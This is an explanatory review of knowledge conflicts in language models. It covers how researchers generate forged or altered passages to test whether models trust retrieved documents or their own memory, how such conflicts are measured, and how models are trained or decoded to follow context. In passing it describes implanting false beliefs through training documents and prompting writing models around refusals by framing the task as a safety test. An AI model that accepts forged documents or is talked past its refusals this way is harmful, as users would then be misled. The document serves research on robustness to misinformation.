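# Machine-generated knowledge conflicts and how language models are taught to resolve them

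## What a knowledge conflict is and how it is measured

A knowledge conflict arises when a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has to answer a question on which its information disagrees. Parametric knowledge is what the model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts; researchers also call it the model's memory or prior. Contextual knowledge is what is in the model's input, such as a web page or a remark by the user. The weights stop changing when training ends, and retraining is expensive, so developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents and adds them to the input for the model to answer from. RAG helps keep answers current, but it also makes conflicts unavoidable because fetching a document doesn't change the weights.

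Researchers create such conflicts because waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use would be slow. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds the answer to a question in a passage and replaces it with another name, date or number. One question is whom the United States fought in World War I. In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" and leaves the rest of the text the same. The model in this example still answered "Germany" after reading the altered passage.

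The model ignored its document but got the history right. Longpre and colleagues counted the answer as a failure because they wanted systems whose answers change when the documents change, but anyone worried about forged documents would count it as a success.

### Three kinds of conflict

The usual classification comes from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*. The Taiwan passage is a case of context-memory conflict, in which the input contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between passages in the input, whatever the model remembers. It would have occurred if the search component had returned one passage with Germany and another with Taiwan. An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within the model's parametric knowledge, so it can occur without any document in the input. For example, if the training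 data includes web pages that disagree about the length of a river, the model may give one figure when asked "How long is the river?" and another when asked "What is the river's length?".

Context-memory conflicts have received by far the most attention. Xu and colleagues trace them to two causes, the passage of time and misinformation, which call for opposite responses. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give an example of the first in *Memory vs. Context?*. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final has an outdated fact in memory and should defer to a newer document. If the document is a forgery, the model should rely on its memory instead. The model can't tell which case it is in from the disagreement alone.

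Inter-context conflicts are more varied than the Germany and Taiwan pair. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types, and in some of them both texts can be true, such as when they differ in perspective or one is more specific than the other. Across 5,781 samples and seven models, the study found that models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the input. This can be a problem for RAG, where the order of the documents may have little to do with their truth.

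Few studies have examined intra-memory conflict, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) names only two notable earlier ones. One of them produced a dataset that Augenstein (2025) describes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. The dataset separates static facts from temporal ones, which change over time, and from disputable ones, which depend on the viewpoint. To measure the conflict within a model's memory, Augenstein's group used semantic entropy, which captures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. Semantic entropy is low when a model words the same answer ten different ways and high when its answers split evenly between two incompatible ones.

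### Right and wrong memory, right and wrong text

The model's memory and the text can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names three of them.

| | The text is right | The text is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory is right** | Agreement | Resistance |
| **Memory is wrong** | Correction | Both wrong (no name) |

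The Taiwan passage calls for resistance if the standard is historical truth. Correction occurs, for example, when a model does not know who worked out that stars consist mainly of hydrogen and helium, and then reads a passage about the astronomer Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin. Agreement involves no conflict, but testers include it because a method for handling conflicts can make previously correct answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues leave out the fourth cell, where neither memory nor text has the right answer, because their method only shifts weight between the two. Such cases surely occur in practice, and the best response is probably to search further or decline to answer.

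A test that covers only one cell can give a perfect score to a program that makes no decisions. A program that copies the most relevant name from any passage it is given would get full marks on correction and agreement, but none on resistance. One that ignores its documents would get a perfect score on resistance and fail every correction item.

Real models have come close to the copying program. Jiang and colleagues tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) on questions sorted by what each model already knew. Given the documents and no special method, the models got between 60% and 91% of the correction items exactly right, but only between 1% and 5% of the resistance items. They scored between 72% and 94% on the same resistance questions with no document, so they usually knew the right answer but gave a wrong one after reading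 a single false passage. Testing only the correction items would have made these models appear to handle conflict well.

### The memorization ratio

The oldest measure in the field, and still a common one, is the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues. They took only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, showed it the altered passage, and sorted its new answers into three groups: the original answer (Germany), the substitute (Taiwan), and anything else. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes, then

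memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives 200 original answers, 500 substitutes and 300 other answers on 1,000 altered items, the share of original answers among originals and substitutes is 200/700, or about 29%. Longpre and colleagues measured 29.5% for T5, an early Google model, on altered versions of questions from its own training set.

The ratio leaves out the 300 other answers, so a model that gave 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 993 pieces of nonsense would also score 29%. This matters because the discarded answers are often the worst ones, where the conflict has led the model to give neither the original answer nor the substitute. When Longpre and colleagues read 40 discarded answers from items like the Taiwan one, they found that the model had made up 19 that were in neither the passage nor the answer key. For example, one passage was altered to say that "El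 Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Another 8 of the 40 were original or substitute answers in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which the strict string matching had missed.

Later researchers have tended to keep the third group. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a study of five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports "neither" as a separate outcome. It then checks its results by counting those answers first as reliance on memory and then as reliance on the text. Applied to the 1,000 items above, this check puts reliance on memory at 50% on the first count and 20% on the second. Unlike the single figure of 29%, this range shows how much the 300 "neither" answers could affect the result.

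Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, had a different complaint. The ratio boils a model down to a single number, and it applies only where someone has chosen the text to contradict the memory. They proposed comparing the whole spread of probabilities over possible answers, with the passage and without it. Their persuasion score for a passage is

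sum over all answers a of p(a with passage) × ln [ p(a with passage) / p(a without passage) ]

The persuasion score is zero when the passage doesn't change the model's answer probabilities, and it grows as they move. For example, a model might give Germany 90% and Taiwan 10% without a passage, then 60% and 40% with the altered passage. Germany is still the most likely answer, so the memorization ratio counts this as an answer from memory, as if the passage had no effect. The persuasion score is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, which reflects the considerable shift in probabilities. Averaging the score over many passages gives a susceptibility score, which measures how easily text can shift the model's answers about a given person or place.

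The finer measure needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide. It measures how far the answers moved, regardless of whether they moved towards the truth, and it does not always correspond to the model's final answer. Du and colleagues checked whether passages whose answer the model adopted had higher scores than passages whose answer it did not. The difference was statistically significant for 59% of the 122 topics on open questions, and for only 34% on yes-or-no questions.

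A low memorization ratio can also mean that the model had no memory of the answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, but the model was given the original passage when it answered and could have read "Germany" there. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, and some of the smaller ones almost never stuck to memory on questions about who wrote a book. Those same models named the right author 0% of the time when asked without a conflicting statement, so their low ratios don't show that they favored the text over something they remembered.

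### Finding out what a model already believes

Before testing a context-memory conflict, a tester has to find out how the model would answer on its own. The usual word for this answer is "belief," which need not mean more than an answer the model gives consistently.

The basic method is to question the model without giving it any documents, as in a closed-book exam. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) asked for both an answer and the background supporting it, on the grounds that an answer alone is only the conclusion of what the model has stored. It discarded replies of "Unknown" but kept wrong answers. Wrong beliefs are also stored in the weights, and there would be no correction items without them.

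A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Asking the question repeatedly gives stronger evidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and kept a question only if every model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. Of 142 usable exam questions in health, psychology and economics, 86 met this standard.

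Repeating a question doesn't control for the effect of its wording, which can be larger than the effect of chance. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing the form of the question, while keeping the conflicting statement the same, could change how often a model stuck to its memory by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, when they replaced a plain question about a country's capital with a sentence to complete that began "Of course". To address this, Jiang and colleagues asked each question in three wordings. They took the model's most likely answer to each, sampled more answers to check whether the first was stable, and dropped any fact for which the answers to the three wordings did not agree.

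*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest standard. It tests each fact with four questions, each answered eight times, and counts the fact as known only if most of the gradable replies to every question are right. Two of the questions reverse the fact, asking, for example, who first played at the Boardwalk club rather than where Oasis first played. The paper also tests whether the model can complete the fact when shown the Wikipedia text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do so for 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between 25% and 33% when they didn't reason before answering. A model that fails a closed-book question may therefore still have the fact in its weights, and a document that seems to correct the model may only be helping it recall what it already stores.

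A model can answer consistently and still hold a belief only shallowly. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a model trained on false documents to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it is unclear which law it believed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) addresses this problem by testing whether a model uses a fact as well as whether it states it. The tests check whether the model relies on the fact when debugging code or making a rough estimate, and whether it still asserts the fact after a user has pushed back twice. Measuring the model's confidence cannot replace such tests. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 models, compared beliefs of equal probability and found that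 those that fitted less stably with the model's other beliefs changed more under repeated challenge in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

This filtering leaves only the facts that models have learned most firmly. The cleanest experiments therefore reveal the least about partly learned facts, for which a document would be most useful.

### Four views of what the model should do

None of these measures defines a good score. A memorization ratio of 29% is too high if the documents are accurate and too low if they are forged. Xu and colleagues complained in 2024 that methods for handling conflicts pursued contradictory goals because their designers had not distinguished outdated memories from false documents. Researchers have since held four competing views of what the goal should be.

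- **Follow the text.** The model should answer from its document even where its memory disagrees, since the user or developer supplied the document for that purpose.
- **Weigh the text against memory.** The model should go with whichever is likelier to be right in the case at hand, which sometimes means overruling the document.
- **Go by the source.** How far the model trusts a claim should depend on who made it and how reliable they are.
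- **Report the disagreement.** The model should tell the user that its information conflicts, and where each claim comes from, instead of silently choosing a side.

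## How conflicting facts are generated automatically

Researchers have tested all four views mainly on conflicts they generated themselves, and their methods of generating them have affected the results. A model may ignore a passage in which a program has swapped one name but accept an equally false claim in a convincing article written by another model. Comparing scores across datasets therefore means little unless the reader knows how each dataset was made.

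### Swapping one name for another

Entity substitution is the oldest of these methods and takes the least effort. The program of Longpre and colleagues, which replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", starts from existing questions that come with an answer and a passage containing it. It uses name-recognition software to keep only the questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. It also links each answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which lists other names for the same thing. The program then chooses a replacement and substitutes it for every mention of the answer in the passage.

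There are four policies for choosing the replacement. Corpus substitution takes another answer of the same type from the same set of questions, so one person's name replaces another's. Type swap takes an answer of a different type to produce nonsense. Popularity substitution takes an answer from anywhere in Wikidata, provided its monthly Wikipedia page views fall within a chosen range. Alias substitution uses another name for the same thing, and it serves as a control because it changes the wording but not the fact.

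Longpre and colleagues illustrate the policies with the question of whom you meet at the gates of heaven. In the original passage, Saint Peter guards the gates. The researchers also rated 80 to 100 passages of each kind by hand.

| Policy | Who guards the gates | New answer fits the grammar | Human reader picks the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
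| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |

Human readers missed the intended answer in 9% of the untouched passages, and corpus substitution raised that rate to 18%. That is tolerable for averages over thousands of items, but any single item may be faulty.

Longpre and colleagues then trained T5 models to answer questions from passages, one on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. After corpus substitution, the Natural Questions model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the NewsQA model up to 75%. They concluded that such models were unlikely to rely on a document over what they had memorized.

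Much of that memory came from the question-answering training itself. The Natural Questions model's memorization ratio was 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in the training set. When the answers had appeared there, the ratio grew with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to at least 50% at 11 billion.

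The choice of replacement also mattered. On familiar questions, the model adopted famous names more readily than obscure ones. When a name replaced a date or a number, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time, which is sensible because such edits can produce nonsense, such as a war that began in "the United Nations". In the alias control, the model answered with neither name in at least 15% of cases, although the fact had not changed. Some errors in substitution tests must therefore come from the editing rather than from a conflict.

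### Having a model write the false passage

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues argued that swapping names in a passage produces unconvincing false evidence. One of their altered passages reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." Given this passage, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The mentions of the USA and the monument both point to the original answer, and a reader who considered them would suspect a mistake. An answer that seems to come from the model's memory may therefore rest on these leftover clues.

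The alternative was to have a model write the whole passage, starting from the answer and background the tested model gave without documents. In one example, ChatGPT named Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France and explained that the city's central location made it a good seat of government. A program then replaced Paris with Néma, a town in Mauritania, and ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting the new answer. According to this counter-evidence, an official French government website lists Néma as the capital, and the royal palace stands there.

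If the tested model's own answer is wrong, the program uses the true answer as the replacement. ChatGPT answered that Martin Ransohoff had produced the film *The Cardinal*, so the counter-evidence for that question credits the real producer, Otto Preminger. The dataset tests whether models accept corrections as well as whether they resist false evidence. Without documents, GPT-4 wrongly answered almost half of the questions in PopQA, the larger of the two question sets. A low memorization ratio for GPT-4 on PopQA would therefore reflect many cases where the evidence corrected the model and many where it misled the model.

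The items then go through two filters. First, an entailment model checks that each passage supports its answer. It was right on 99% of 200 examples checked by hand. Second, the tested model reads the background it wrote and answers the question again. If its answer changes, the item is removed, because there was no stable answer to contradict. Vicuna-33B, an open model from 2023, changed its answer on 16.6% of the PopQA items at this stage, and Llama 2 70B on only 2.3%.

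Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, 9,544 remained for GPT-4 after all the filters, and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Because each model is tested on its own set of questions, a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect which questions remained.

### Stubborn towards swaps, receptive to fluent text

Xie and colleagues gave both kinds of passage to the same eight models from 2023. The models tended to keep their own answers when shown passages with swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but they changed their answers when shown written counter-evidence. On PopQA questions with two passages that both supported the false or corrected answer, the memorization ratio ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM 2, with GPT-4 at 8.9%.

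Even those ratios probably overstate the models' tendency to reject conflicting evidence. When the researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer, they traced 34 to problems with the test item. In these cases, the passage was ambiguous, the claim went against common sense, or the question hinted at the answer.

However, the comparison changes more than one thing, because a written passage removes the leftover clues but also adds invented support for the new answer. A further test with ChatGPT indicates that this support has its own effect. ChatGPT chose the counter-answer 56.7% of the time when it read a full passage for each side, but only 18.8% of the time when the researchers cut the counter-evidence down to a bare claim, which contains no leftover clues. Cutting down the passage that agreed with ChatGPT's memory hardly changed anything.

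The swaps in this study were also easy to detect. The program edited background passages that the tested model had generated from memory, so the text around the new name was full of details the model associated with the old one. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, edited human-written passages, and their models had just been trained on similar questions. The reversal between 2021 and 2023 therefore has several causes besides the fluency of the text.

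When models received one passage supporting each answer, memorization ratios on PopQA rose, ranging from 43% for ChatGPT to 65% for GPT-4. GPT-4 reached 80% on questions about the most popular entities. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A more mundane explanation is that the tested model had written the passage supporting its memorized answer, and may have chosen that answer because the wording was familiar.

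The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama 2 7B had a memorization ratio of 33% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 83% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports the opposite of Llama 2's pattern, a preference for earlier evidence, mainly in summaries by newer models. A dataset that always puts the false passage in the same place would therefore also measure the effect of passage order.

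### From a database entry to a finished question

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted enough conflicts for training as well as testing, so in *CONFLICTBANK* they started from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. They took the 100 most frequent relations and kept one triple for each combination of subject and relation, which gave them 2,863,205 facts.

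In one of these triples, the actress Anne Hathaway (subject) received (relation) a Primetime Emmy Award (object). The program turns the triple into a sentence with a template and replaces the Emmy with the Hugo, a science fiction award. It then makes three kinds of conflict from this swap. A misinformation conflict simply states the false claim. A temporal conflict adds a future date, because a past date might coincide with a real change the model had already learned about. For a semantic conflict, Llama 3 70B gives the subject a new description, so that the claim is about someone else with the same name. Llama then writes a passage for each claim in the style of Wikipedia, a news report or a book.

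| Version | Claim | Passage written by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| True | Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award | Encyclopedia entry about her 2010 award for a voice role in *The Simpsons* |
| Misinformation | Hathaway received a Hugo Award | News report on her debut novel, "Stellar Echoes" |
| Temporal | Hathaway received a Hugo Award on 20 April 2033 | Book passage about her move from acting to fiction |
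| Semantic | Anne Hathaway, an "American writer", received a Hugo Award | Book passage about a novelist in a small New York apartment |

The finished question asks which award Anne Hathaway received. The options are the Hugo, the Emmy, "uncertain" and an unrelated prize for fiction.

Three filters then remove bad items. A search for phrases such as "I apologize" removes passages in which the model refused to invent facts. An entailment model removes passages that do not support their claim. Finally, a classifier that Su and colleagues trained on data from Xie and colleagues removes pairs in which the false passage does not contradict the true one.

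| Passages left | True | Misinformation | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 |
| Without refusals | 2,687,972 | 2,601,469 | 2,535,547 | 2,657,879 |
| After the entailment check | 1,991,218 | 1,878,340 | 1,650,026 | 1,934,269 |
| After the conflict check | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 |

The third row adds up to the 7.45 million claim-evidence pairs for which the dataset is known. The claim is true in almost two million of them. The 553,117 test questions come from the roughly 19% of original facts for which all four versions passed every filter. Writing the eleven million passages took 120 hours on 16 graphics processors. The method appeals because human writers could not work that fast.

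Su and colleagues tested twelve open models from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 families, all released in 2023 or 2024. They used only questions that a model answered correctly both without a passage and with the true one. Every memorization ratio was below 50% when the models read only a contradicting passage, and above 50% when they also read the true one. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' findings, and it counts against the idea that models merely prefer their own wording, since Llama 3 70B wrote the passages for all of them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Su and colleagues also report ratios below 10% for Llama 2 70B in what appears to be the same two-passage test.

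Larger models abandoned their answers more often in the two-passage test. In the Llama 2 family, the ratio fell by 5 points from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters and by another 6 points at 70 billion. Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues had both found the opposite with swapped names. Xie and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at detecting incoherent text. If so, greater ability helps a model reject clumsy edits but doesn't protect it from well-written false passages.

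### Defects that survive the filters

The Hathaway item is seriously flawed because people can win more than one award, and the true passage itself mentions her Academy Award. A Hugo in 2033 would not contradict an Emmy in 2010, and neither would a prize for a novelist of the same name. Keeping only one triple for each subject and relation removes the other true answers from the dataset without making them false. Many of the 100 relations have the same problem, including schools attended, past employers and memberships.

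When Su and colleagues made the questions more specific, adding the year for temporal conflicts and a description of the person for semantic ones, the memorization ratio of Llama 3 70B fell from 67.5% to 8.3%. They took this as a sign that detailed text makes a model trust its document. It is at least as likely that the model had been giving reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, and that it picked the applicable passage once the question specified the year or which Anne Hathaway was meant. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, likewise complain that the dataset reduces conflicts to a mismatch between two answers.

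A model writing a false passage can also include true facts from its training. Five volunteers each read 200 of the finished examples and reported one doubtful case. The passage was supposed to support the false claim that an engineer, Daniel Rousse, had worked for the Technical University of Liberec. Llama 3 70B instead wrote that he had earned his doctorate there and was now a professor at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, which is the true answer. Su and colleagues kept the example because they judged that the overall conflict remained. But a model that answers "Montreal" has read the passage correctly, and the memorization ratio counts its answer as a failure to do so.

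Refusals are easier to catch, though a list of phrases will miss any refusal worded differently. The phrase search removed about 9% of the misinformation passages, 11% of the temporal ones and 6% of the passages for true claims, so the model was sometimes reluctant, or at least apologetic, even when the claim was true. As of late 2026, researchers still plan for refusals. Luo and colleagues told their writing model at length that the text was for a safety test, that nobody would publish it and that declining to write it would protect no one.

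Errors in the answer key do the most damage because they make right answers count as wrong. *ConflictRAG* (2026) used GPT-4o to insert conflicts into 375 items based on Natural Questions and included another 125 without a conflict. A human check of 100 items found that 91% of the insertions were accurate. With about one in eleven faulty, a difference of a few points between two methods could be an artefact, and the researchers sensibly used the set only as a supplement. It is safer to let the model write evidence but never the answer key. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* does this with GPT-5, and people re-check every item whose answer the new text might change.

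Human checks on samples of 200 can establish that most items are sound, but they are less informative about the rare items on which a strong model disagrees with the answer key. Those items determine the model's score once it gets nearly everything else right, so reading the failures is a better check than reading a random sample. Of the 50 items that Xie and colleagues read, 34 were faulty.

### Conflicts that no single name reveals

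Newer methods try to make conflicts that are harder to spot. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) starts from a small network of connected Wikidata facts instead of a single triple. It gives OpenAI's o3-mini one fact together with its neighbours and asks for a contradiction that takes several steps to find. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins includes the municipality of Novo Jardim. The altered version is that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. Neither statement mentions the original fact, so a reader has to combine them and also know that a municipality belongs to only one state.

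GPT-4o-mini turned the original and altered networks into prose, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the conversion. People selected the examples that o3-mini imitated and later discarded its trivial or incoherent results, which left 1,080 pairs of passages. Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could detect a contradiction and locate it, rather than which side it favored. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's o1, detected 65% of the conflicts on average and located all the contradictions in 41% of the pairs. On ECON, an older generated set with mostly single-fact conflicts, the averages were 75% and 57%. A model can hardly resolve a conflict sensibly without detecting it, so tests built on swapped names probably make resolving conflicts look easier than it is.

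Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, create conflicts between prose and database entries. Many companies give their models both, and the two can disagree. Three experts checked the true database entries and kept only those they all accepted. GPT-4o then proposed plausible wrong answers, a program put them into the entries, and GPT-4o wrote matching false passages in the style of Wikipedia. The dataset is called ConflictQA, a name that others also use for the data of Xie and colleagues.

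GPT-5.1 answered 87% of the simpler questions exactly right when both sources were true. Its score fell to 32% with false database entries and true prose, and to 52% with true entries and false prose. The false entries lowered accuracy more even though a program had made them by simple entity substitution, probably because a triple has no surrounding text that could reveal the swap. This explanation is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's rejection of bare claims in 2023, but the models differ, and a database entry may look more authoritative than an unsupported sentence.

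Adding pictures brings back leftover clues, because a picture can show that the text is false. Jia and colleagues paired photographs with false descriptions, such as one calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower, and people checked the results. GPT-4o mini kept its original answer 78% of the time when the description misnamed what was pictured, and 54% of the time when the false statement concerned something a photograph can't show, such as a year of birth. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar gap (81% and 50%), but InternVL3-8B showed almost none. Jia and colleagues concluded that models that handle images rely more on memory than text models do. For two of the three models, however, much of that difference could arise because the picture shows that the description is wrong.

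### Plausible errors in expert subjects

Luo and colleagues published the most elaborate recent pipeline in November 2026. A model first removes trivia from their exam questions and picks the most plausible wrong option for each of the rest. In one question, a young man arrives at a hospital with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds and no audible heartbeat. The right treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart, and the model picked draining the space around the lungs as the wrong answer.

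A model then writes an argument for that answer, and another model turns the argument into a LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia article and a research paper. The normal breath sounds in the question are evidence against the wrong answer, much as the Washington Monument was evidence against London. Here, though, the article explains that breath sounds may seem normal early on or be hard to judge in a noisy emergency room, and it cites a standard trauma manual. The instructions also forbid words such as "surprisingly" that might suggest the claim is unusual.

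Luo and colleagues also used the same pipeline to write documents for the correct answers, with identical instructions and no hint about which answer was true. This gives them a control that Xie and colleagues lacked, since any reaction to a true document must come from something other than the planted error. The tested models occasionally objected to the true documents, and the researchers suspect that the writing models had added false or imprecise details. The control is also limited because a capable writing model can probably recognise a wrong answer without a label, so identical instructions don't guarantee that it argues equally well for both answers.

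The study also compared its own conflicts with older ones on the same five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. All five could reliably supply the correct facts. They were least likely to follow the passages in FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark that contradicts common knowledge with claims such as the Moon being made of marshmallows. On the other sets, including the data of Xie and colleagues, they gave the false answer in most cases, and most often on the new psychology questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the correct answer more often than the other three.

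Three years of progress have not removed the effect that Xie and colleagues described. The same model can reject a crudely forged document and accept a carefully forged one. A developer who tests only with absurd claims will conclude that the model resists false documents, when it may resist only those that its users would also recognise as false.

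## The view that the model should follow the text it is given

Most early researchers on knowledge conflicts assumed that a model should answer from the document it is given, mainly because models are hard to retrain. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, point out that retraining a model to correct one fact may also disturb its other knowledge. The new training data is also hard to prepare, because many different sentences can state or imply the old fact. Adding the new fact to the input avoids both problems, as long as the model uses it.

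Users also supply documents because they want the model to use them. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs the terms of that contract, however unusual they are. And readers can check an answer against its source if it came from the document, but not if it came from the model's weights.

Holders of this view want models to follow only some texts. Li and colleagues want a model to favor a relevant passage over its memory, and its memory over an irrelevant passage. They count a passage as relevant if it implies an answer to the question, even if that answer is false.

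### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues traced part of the problem to how developers train question-answering models. During training, some of the passages supplied by a search component don't contain the answer. The model still has to produce the right answer, so it learns to rely on memory. Models trained with a worse search component had higher memorization ratios. Training on passages that always contained the answer largely fixed this, but labelling such passages by hand is expensive.

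Longpre and colleagues therefore tried a less demanding remedy. Wherever a retrieved passage contained the answer, their program added a copy of the passage to the training data, replaced the answer with another name, and made that name the correct answer. When a model trains on the Taiwan passage, with "Taiwan" as the correct answer, remembering "Germany" doesn't help it. The copies amounted to a quarter of the original training set.

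| Questions | Memorization ratio | Exactly right answers on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with unseen answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| From NewsQA, a different dataset | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

Reliance on memory almost disappeared. The model got worse on the questions it was trained on, where memorizing had helped, and better on questions where it had little to remember. The paper's introduction reports the gains of 4 to 7 points as F1 scores, which give credit for partly right answers, but the detailed results count only exact matches.

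This training does not teach a model to ignore irrelevant passages, which search components often return. Li and colleagues added such passages to the training data and set the answer the model had given without any document as the correct one. For the altered passages, they used a T5 model to generate plausible false answers. In one example, Russia replaced Hungary as the country where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. They call the method knowledge-aware fine-tuning.

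After this training, PaLM 540B, a very large Google model from 2022, followed altered passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, so the ordinary version must have followed them less than 5% of the time. Cleaner training data helped even without altered passages. When Li and colleagues used the model's own answers as the targets for irrelevant passages and left out their noisiest dataset, the share of altered test passages that the smaller PaLM 62B followed rose from 15% to 52%.

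Training on false passages apparently taught the models to read a passage without memorizing the false facts in it. Li and colleagues checked this by asking the training questions again without documents. PaLM 540B gave the false answers 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before training, and the largest increase in any of the five models was about one percentage point.

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and the passage says Brazil, the model should answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. If the passage is blank or random, the answer from the passage should be "unanswerable". A T5 model with 11 billion parameters followed 67% of altered passages after ordinary training and 85% after the two-answer training.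 Its accuracy on unaltered passages fell by about one point.

The passage influenced the second answer, which was supposed to come from memory alone. With altered passages, the two answers were identical 18% of the time. For example, on a question about the man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model's answer from memory was Scott Disick when it was given the original passage and Kanye West when it was given the altered one.

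### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, found a way to make a model follow its document without training it. A model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every candidate a probability. Context-aware decoding calculates these probabilities twice, once with the document (p_ctx) and once without it (p_prior), and gives each candidate the score

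p_ctx × (p_ctx / p_prior)^α

The program then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 0, the model chooses its words as usual. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose the model gives Germany a probability of 0.8 and Taiwan 0.01 from memory alone, and the altered passage changes these to 0.3 and 0.6.

| Candidate | Without the document | With the document | Score at α = 1 |
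|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.8) = 0.1125 |
| Taiwan | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.01) = 36 |

Taiwan's share of the two rises from 67% to 99.7%. The model would have chosen Taiwan without the method, but the method can also reverse a choice. If Germany had still led by 0.6 to 0.3 with the passage, the scores would be 0.45 for Germany and 9 for Taiwan, and Taiwan would win with 95% of the total.

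On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, the method raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained on question answering, gained much less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that the method also takes about twice as much computing, because the model has to process every step twice.

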